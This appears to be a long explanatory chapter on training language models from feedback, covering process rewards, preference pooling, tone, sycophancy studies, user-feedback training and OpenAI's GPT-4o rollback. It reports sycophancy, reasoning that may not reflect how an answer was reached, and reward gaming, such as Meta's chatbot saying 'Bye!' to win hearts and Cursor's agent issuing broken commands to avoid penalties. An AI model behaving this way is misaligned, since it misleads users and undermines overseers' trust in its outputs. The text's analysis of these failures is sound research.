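Outside formal proof, process feedback can penalise reasoning that is correct but unexpected. In Palandye and colleagues' scheme, a step earns credit only if its result matches a calculation in the reference solution. If the reference multiplies 80 by 0.25, a draft that halves £80 to £40 and then halves £40 to £20 earns only half the marks, although both steps are right.

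Lightman and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving their labellers the final answer but no worked solution. Mang and colleagues' rubrics are meant to accept any valid method, but their reward model doesn't change during training, so it may undervalue sound approaches that the model being trained discovers later. Some labelling rules make the problem worse. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, has instructions to mark a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify. This rule excludes claims that nobody can check, but it also excludes correct steps that are hard to verify.

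Estimating a step's value from continuations doesn't require anyone to recognise the method, but the model has to be able to complete the solution. If it rarely completes a clever approach successfully, the first step of that approach gets a low value, and training makes the model less likely to try it again.

The objection is most serious where results are easy to measure and good methods are hard to understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A program can score a layout on power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

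### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Process feedback on written reasoning assumes that the model used that reasoning. A model might arrive at £20 some other way inside its network and write "25% of £80" because such working usually comes before such an answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) acknowledges that researchers can't verify that a model's written reasoning was necessary for its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the computation happens in the network's internal activations, which the text may not describe.

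Mang and colleagues found indirect evidence of such shortcuts. They made their outcome-trained model answer mathematics problems without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems where it had earlier produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% where it had produced another kind of unsound solution. The model may have memorised some of these answers in pretraining. But having the correct answer among 64 candidates doesn't mean the model knew it, and the experiment doesn't show that the model used this shortcut when it wrote out its reasoning.

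A developer can test whether an answer depends on a particular step by changing that step. If the developer replaces £80 with £60 in the working and the model still concludes that the refund is £20, the £20 probably didn't come from that line. If the refund changes to £15, the model did use the figure, at least in the altered version.

Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

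The shop can make the refund answer depend on the steps by dividing the work between the model and a program. The model extracts the order total and the percentage, and the program checks both against the shop's records before multiplying them. If the model wrongly extracts £100 and 20%, the program rejects the figures before calculating a refund, even though they would have given the right result.

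## Feedback on tone and on fit with the reader

A program can confirm that a refund is right, but not that the customer will like the email announcing it. Suppose the shop has refunded a duplicate delivery charge of £4.95, and the model drafts two replies:

- "We have refunded the second delivery charge of £4.95. The payment will reach your account within five working days."
- "Good spot! We did charge you twice for delivery, so £4.95 is on its way back to you. It should land within five working days."

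Both replies give the same correct facts, but they differ in tone, which is the attitude and register of an output, such as formal, warm or blunt. Which one is better depends on fit, meaning how well an output suits its reader, purpose and setting. The first reply suits a company's accounts department, and the second suits a regular customer who writes with emojis. Fit covers more than tone. If the accounts department needs an order number, both replies fit badly because neither includes one.

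An employee who compares the drafts without knowing the reader can't tell which is better, because that depends on the reader. If one employee imagines the accounts department and another the regular customer, they will choose different replies and neither will be wrong. If the shop records the reader along with each choice, a reward model can learn to score the formal reply higher for the accounts department and the chatty reply higher for the regular customer. Otherwise it can only learn which reply people prefer overall.

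### A majority that always wins

If 60% of customers prefer the formal reply and 40% the chatty one, and the shop pools their choices, the difference between the two rewards under the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Despite this small difference, a model that simply maximises reward will write formally every time, so 40% of customers will always get the reply they like less. The model would also write formally every time if the split were 51 to 49.

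The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this only if it is strong. If the two replies start out equally likely, a penalty weight of β = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split, while a much smaller β almost eliminates the chatty reply.

If 60% of customers prefer a formal reply and 40% an informal one, a model that reproduces this split at random matches a customer's preference 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always writes formally. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about which customers prefer which reply.

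The majority's choice can also have the lower average rating. Suppose the 60% would rate the formal reply 7 out of 10 and the chatty one 6, while the 40% would rate the chatty reply 8 and the formal one 3. The chatty reply then averages 6.8 and the formal one 5.4. Pooled comparisons can't reveal this, because a slight preference and a strong one each count as one choice.

### Taste or error

A 60/40 split can come from opposing tastes or from customers who are all nearly indifferent, each choosing the formal reply 60% of the time. The shop could tell which by showing the same customers the same pair again a few weeks later. Customers with settled tastes would repeat their choice, while nearly indifferent ones would do so only 52% of the time. If 82% repeated it, one explanation would be that everyone has a settled taste but picks the wrong reply 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

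People disagree about model outputs. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and for some pairs the judgements were spread almost evenly across the options. They attribute this to individual preferences, which is plausible when a request has many good answers. But they measured disagreement by the entropy of the 25 judgements. Entropy can be equally high whether people have different tastes or choose carelessly, so it remains unknown how much of the disagreement is due to taste.

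Some disagreement between raters comes from how they use the scale rather than from taste or error. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate the empathy of replies from 1 to 5. The raters used the scale very differently, but they generally agreed on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. They were judging tone, not fit with the reader. Customers can agree that "Good spot!" is the friendlier opening and still disagree about whether they want to receive it.

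AI judges can also err because of which reply comes first in the prompt. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, have the judge compare each pair of replies twice, once in each order. If the verdict changes, they leave the pair out of training.

### Writing the style down

The shop can decide which tone it wants and set this out in a style guide. The guide might require formal replies to businesses, friendly ones to everyone else, and no jokes in answers to complaints. Employees and AI judges can check replies against such rules more consistently than they can judge whether a tone is "good". But customers may not like the tone the shop has chosen, and carelessly worded rules can reward the wrong behaviour.

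Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this with 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They had the language model Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

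The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics that favoured the opposite of each quality. They tested how often each copy went along with claims it should have challenged. The average was 39.9% for the desirable qualities and 36.9% for their opposites, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, about 6 percentage points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

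These effects are modest, and the researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to make a judge favour agreement. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the gaps went in both directions. Still, the shop would be wise to replace "be supportive" with something like "acknowledge the inconvenience", which a reply can do while correcting a mistake.

### Instructions at the time of use

A prompt can set the tone for each reply without any training, but its effects are hard to predict. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth everywhere also lowered the model's score on trivia questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. Asking for warmth only when the content was emotional lowered mathematics accuracy by only 1.1 points and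 gave the best trivia score.

With the Llama model, by contrast, the prompt asking for warmth everywhere raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because such a detailed prompt led the model to reason more carefully. The same prompt lowered its medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. A shop should therefore recheck the accuracy of replies whenever it changes its tone instructions or its model.

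### Learning one reader's taste

A few choices can reveal a lot about a customer. Suppose customers choose the style they prefer, formal or chatty, in 80% of comparisons. Before a new customer makes any choice, the odds that they prefer formal replies are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Customers who prefer chatty replies are four times as likely to choose one as customers who prefer formal replies, so one chatty choice divides the odds by four, to 0.375, a probability of 27%. A second chatty choice lowers the probability to 9%.

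Real tastes vary in more ways, including length, humour and detail, so it matters which comparisons a customer sees. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, describe each output with a list of numerical features and assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The aim is to learn that user's weights from as few choices as possible. For a single feature, the information in a comparison of two outputs is

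p(1 − p) × d²

where p is the probability that the user picks the first output, and d is the difference between the outputs on that feature. A choice that could go either way thus provides about 2.8 times as much information as one the model could predict with 90% confidence. Comparing two drafts that differ twice as much in formality would provide four times as much, if p stayed the same.

The probability p depends on the weights, which are unknown at the start, so Schacht and colleagues plan the comparisons as if every option were equally likely to win. Their method needed fewer comparisons than random selection to personalise an image generator. However, the users were simulated, some by a language model, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for people who change their minds.

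If the shop has too little data on each person, it can train one reward model for each group, such as businesses and private customers. The pooling problem then recurs within each group, because some business customers like chatty emails. Jiang and colleagues note that much research on differing preferences relies on predefined traits such as demographics, and argue that models need to adapt to individuals to avoid stereotypes.

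Asking directly is often simpler. A setting in the customer's account could offer "brief and formal" or "friendly", and the model could ask during the conversation whether the customer needs an invoice. The answer would show what the email is for, which the customer's past choices between drafts might not. But customers who want a refund may not want to answer questions first, and someone who chose "friendly" when ordering a gift may want a different tone if it arrives broken.

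### When adapting becomes flattery

A model given information about the reader can change the facts in its reply as well as the tone. Suppose a customer who hates being contradicted, according to their profile, writes, "Your courier lost my parcel again." The shop's records show that a neighbour signed for it. A good reply would explain this gently, but the model might agree that the parcel was lost and apologise.

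Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it more precisely as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users say, want or think of themselves when the model should disagree or at least add a caveat. If a user says a courier lost their parcel, for example, agreeing is appropriate if the courier really did lose it.

To measure how personalisation affects inappropriate agreement, they wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite it, each from an invented person with a known profile. They then tested 14 models with different information placed before the message. The table shows how each kind of information changed the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone.

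| Information before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation containing personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 |

All 14 models agreed more when they had the reader's own profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect seems to come from information about the particular reader. Even without a profile, the models were more likely to agree inappropriately with people who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with people who seemed open to it (14%).

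These percentages don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke it. The experiment also used explicit profiles, while real systems often have only a few scattered facts about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. The shop could have the model work out what happened to the parcel without the profile, then add the profile only to phrase the reply.

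### Whether people's preferences teach sycophancy

An early explanation was that models learn to agree because people reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) applied a statistical model to the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to estimate how features of a response affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The preference model they studied also rewarded truthful responses, so agreement and truth could conflict when the user was wrong.

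Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the question again using HH-RLHF and two other datasets. They had an AI grader score how far each response agreed with the user, then compared the scores of the response people preferred and the one they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
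| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has a fact right. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement with invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters was large, with a gap of 23.4 points between the first and last columns. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the gap was −2.3 points.

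A weak preference can still matter once training amplifies it. Leaving out ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, almost as often as the shop's customers did. A reward model that learned only this overall pattern would favour agreement every time, so it also has to learn which claims deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these comparisons, so their results don't show how far this happens in practice.

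### How often models side with users

Sycophancy is fairly easy to test on factual questions but harder to measure when someone asks for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models' responses with human judgements. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

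On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than people's. Their endorsement rate for statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, was 47%. The paper's main figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people, probably refers to percentage points, because it matches the average of these two results and the forum result, and a relative increase over the forum's baseline of 0% would be undefined.

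The rates count only responses that clearly took a side. For the harmful actions, a typical model gave 1,432 such responses to 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about a tenth of the statements. The endorsements also weren't always gushing, so a rule against a flattering tone would miss some of them. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

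Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Compared with participants whose replies disapproved of their behaviour, those whose replies endorsed it felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. They still rated their replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so training on such ratings would encourage endorsement. The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may arise because disapproval made people more apologetic.

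How much a model should agree with a user depends on what the user wants it to do. Shaoshuai Meng raised questions about the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*. Cheng and colleagues replied that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant, sometimes all at once. People expect different amounts of agreement from each role, so Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. For example, an editor polishing a complaint to a shop about a missing parcel needn't dispute it, but an adviser should point out that a neighbour signed for the parcel.

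### Whether warmth costs accuracy

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the style of the replies as well as their content. Half were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A writer can therefore change a reply's tone without affecting either. It is less clear that training can change a model's tone without changing what it says.

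Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from 8 billion parameters to, by their account, trillions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten conversations and compared each one with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

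The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of questions. On plain questions, their error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it was only 5.2 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in text written by people often goes along with avoiding contradiction, so training a model to be warm may also encourage it to avoid contradicting users.

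Fine-tuning can harm a model for reasons unrelated to tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before the training. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. These results suggest that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors.

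Shi and colleagues disagree. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source, using either warm rewrites or the original replies. The averages below are across the three models.

| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
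| TriviaQA (general facts) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| CounselBench (empathy score) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

The two controls may have given different results because of model size. Small models may lose more when trained on new material, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' study the model that lost general knowledge was the smallest. The controls also measure different effects, because cold rewrites change the tone in the opposite direction, which could offset some of the harm from fine-tuning, while the original replies keep the tone as it was. Neither group ran both controls on the same models. Shi and colleagues' comparison also used plain questions, so it doesn't test the larger errors that Ibrahim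 and colleagues found with sad users or users who stated wrong beliefs.

Next, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version of the examples, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone was adaptive: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm for messages that invited sycophancy, and warm for emotional support. Training on the all-warm version now lowered the average scores on the first three tests in the table by at most one point. Models can evidently keep their factual accuracy after warmth training if the examples suit the task.

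Honesty was more fragile. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the average score fell from 50% to 35% after uniformly warm training, but was 52% after adaptive training. The adaptive version also scored about 15 points higher than the warm one when the researchers used the chatbot conversations. Tone may not be the only cause, because GPT-4o wrote the new replies separately for each version and may have made the answers firmer as well as the wording.

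Adaptive tone didn't eliminate sycophancy. On a multiple-choice test, the Llama model resisted the user's view in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7% before training. The warm models scored highest for perceived empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original and adaptive models.

Emotional messages can reduce a model's accuracy even if it hasn't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering, which is a poor fit for someone who is upset but has asked a medical question. Both kinds of training on the 4,803 examples reduced the drop to about 4 points.

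Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source of examples, but a single reply can need several. An upset customer who is wrong about the missing parcel needs both sympathy and a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, though they say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. The shop could write its own examples, such as "I'm sorry this has been such a worry. Your neighbour signed for the parcel on Tuesday, so it should be next door."

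## Correcting models that are already in use

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an unwanted kettle. The shop's model replies, "You have 60 days," but the shop cut the limit to 30 days last month. The shop can correct the mistake in four ways, which differ in how broadly they apply and how easily they can be reversed.

| Correction | What it reaches | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
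|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the reply | One customer | Until the conversation ends | Send another message |
| Change the text the model reads | Every reply written with that text in the prompt | As long as the text stays there | Restore the old text |
| Change the weights | Potentially every reply, including ones nobody considered | Until later training weakens it | Return to a saved copy or train again |
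| Withdraw the version | Everything that changed since the previous version | Until the next release | Release the version again |

The quickest fix is to correct the reply itself. An employee can write to the customer again with the right limit, or the model can correct itself when the customer mentions that the website lists 30 days. But the model may repeat the mistake to the next customer, and a second message doesn't help someone who has already waited 45 days.

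The text a model reads before answering can include the shop's standing instructions, saved notes about the customer (which developers call memory), and documents that a search program retrieves. If the 60 days came from an old returns page, updating the page corrects every later reply that draws on it, while a note in this customer's memory would correct only the replies to them. Users can make some of these corrections themselves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for example, recommends ChatGPT's custom instructions feature to people who dislike the model's default behaviour.

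If the model still writes "60 days" with the right page in its prompt, perhaps because it learned the old limit from thousands of past replies, the shop may have to change the weights. This correction can spread too far. The model might start telling customers with a faulty kettle that they have 30 days, when their guarantee lasts a year. Nobody can simply delete one correction from the weights afterwards, and returning to a saved copy also removes everything else the model has learned since.

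Withdrawing the new version makes sense if the mistake first appeared with Monday's update. But customers would lose any improvements from the update, and if the previous version reads the same outdated page, it will make the same mistake. To find the cause, the shop can rerun the email several times with the up-to-date page in the prompt, and then with the previous version of the model.

### What users reveal

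The shop first has to learn that the reply was wrong. Some customers rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most evidence is implicit feedback, where quality is inferred from what users do. An employee who changes "60" to "30" before sending a draft supplies an exact correction, although other edits reflect only the employee's taste. A user who asks for a new version may be dissatisfied or just curious. Customers who write back to complain often explain the problem. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because the customer may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not find out about the 30-day limit until day 45.

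Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first reply. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 search all 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange and found feedback in about 13%. The estimates differ partly because Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information. Automatic detection probably also misses a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o-mini, it found 36% of the feedback that people had marked.

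### Why votes can mislead

Suppose the shop collects votes on 2,000 replies. Half are blunt and correct, and half are flattering and wrong.

| Replies | Votes up | Votes down | No vote | Share of votes that are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 blunt, correct | 10 | 20 | 970 | 33% |
| 1,000 flattering, wrong | 30 | 5 | 965 | 86% |

A reward model trained on these votes would strongly favour the flattering replies, although about 97% of customers didn't vote. More customers might have been satisfied with the blunt replies, say 700 compared with 500 for the flattering ones. The table would look the same if 1.4% of satisfied customers and 6.7% of dissatisfied ones voted on blunt replies, while 6% and 1% voted on flattering ones. Collecting ten times as many votes wouldn't help, because the same kinds of customer would still be underrepresented.

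Asking a random sample of customers would reduce this selection bias, provided most of them answered. It would still miss errors that customers haven't noticed yet. To find those, the shop has to check a random sample of all replies against its own policy.

Feedback from real users is skewed in several ways. In the WildChat dataset, Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and they warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to comment. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise models for answering requests the models should have refused.

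### Training on complaints

Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset from users' complaints about model replies. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user wanted and wrote a new reply to suit. They paired this reply, labelled as preferred, with the one that had caused the complaint, labelled as rejected. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both replies. They then trained three small models with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, followed by DPO on the pairs.

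Training on GPT-4's replies raised the score of one of these models, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to general instructions. But the score also reached 32.5% when GPT-4 wrote and ranked answers to ordinary prompts, without user feedback. Most of the gain therefore probably came from GPT-4's answers, and only about two points from user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher with the data that lacked user feedback (40.6%) than with the data that included it (39.4%). User feedback had a clearer advantage, of four points, when Qwen 2 wrote its own replies.

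Liu and colleagues separated the benefit of using a user's complaint from the benefit of having a better model write the training responses. They trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on several datasets from WildChat and tested it on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
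| Original replies, marked by whether users praised or criticised them | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped most on the short questions and did the most harm on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench requests already specify what the user wants. A complaint often reveals a wish that the original request didn't mention. If a customer asks for the returns address and then complains that there was no map, training on the improved reply teaches the model to send maps to people who only want an address.

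In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is more useful than such results imply, and that AI judges overlook its benefits. They had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then revised the answers, with and without a comment on the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real replies that users had criticised.

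| Replies | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When the error was planted and only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B. With real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%.

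The results for real complaints are less certain. An AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with people was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The model also based its judgement on whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours a writer who has read it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that hidden complaints explain only part of the disagreement. Their reward model preferred answers written with the complaint in view only 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, up from 19% when it couldn't.

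Many complaints shouldn't change the weights. Before their test on real replies, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback qualified. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed something about themselves, which should be stored in memory.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use SDPO, the token-by-token form of self-distillation, with the user's next message as feedback and without rewritten replies. An unrelated message, such as a sudden request to multiply 27 by 4, hardly changes the token probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

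Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations with clear feedback raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3% to 51.9%, with small gains on the other tests. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the model's score on difficult maths and coding questions, from 14.0% to 13.4%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but also lost about a point on the difficult questions. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the replies in the logs halved its AlpacaEval 2 score, to 18.9%, because older models had written the replies and users had often been dissatisfied with them.

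The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's replies beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If the shop trained one shared model this way, customers who kept insisting on a 60-day limit could gradually teach it to agree.

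### Two companies' accounts

Meta has tested this kind of training on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests, so the score was a good guide to which version would get more hearts.

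The researchers then used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. Under the highest weight, it sometimes repeated "Bye!" to users who hadn't finished, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the scores they report for both fell. They recommend screening new versions with predicted hearts only alongside separate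 checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Programming tools get a more informative signal, because users either keep the code or change it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding agent on live interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often after such training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The agent also avoided negative rewards by issuing broken commands to other software and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

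Cursor reports that its code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate after being trained on whether users accepted its suggestions. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Acceptance doesn't show that the code was correct, since a programmer may discover a fault weeks later.

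### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failed update involving user ratings is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

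The shop's invented votes can show how this might happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, so the honest reply leads by 0.2. Adding the share of upvotes (0.33 for the honest reply and 0.86 for the flattering one) with a weight of 0.2 reduces the lead to about 0.1. Another change that favours flattery by 0.15 would, on its own, reduce the lead to 0.05. Together, the two changes put the flattering reply ahead by about 0.05.

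OpenAI had tested the combined version before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

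By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI was trying to avoid causing new faults.

In its first account, published on 29 April, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May, it described the votes as one of several changes that may have contributed. Neither account measures how much each change mattered, so the case doesn't show that votes alone made the model sycophantic.

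OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would also help in the kettle example, because a customer who liked the "60 days" reply on the first day would probably rate it differently on day 45.

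### Corrections within a conversation

Models don't always make good use of a user's corrections. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, gave hard problems to GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025. After each wrong answer, a teacher model that had the solution gave a hint. Only about 0.3% of the hints revealed the answer. The models still failed many problems after several hints. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times, despite two detailed corrections.

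The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such conversations about mathematics. The model received a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher could be a copy of the same model, because its advantage came from having the solution. When a teacher helped, training raised the model's score from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on programming problems and from 20.5% to 23.6% on abstract visual puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers hardly changed these scores. Scores on most tasks without a teacher also improved after the conversational training, but the score on a code-editing test fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

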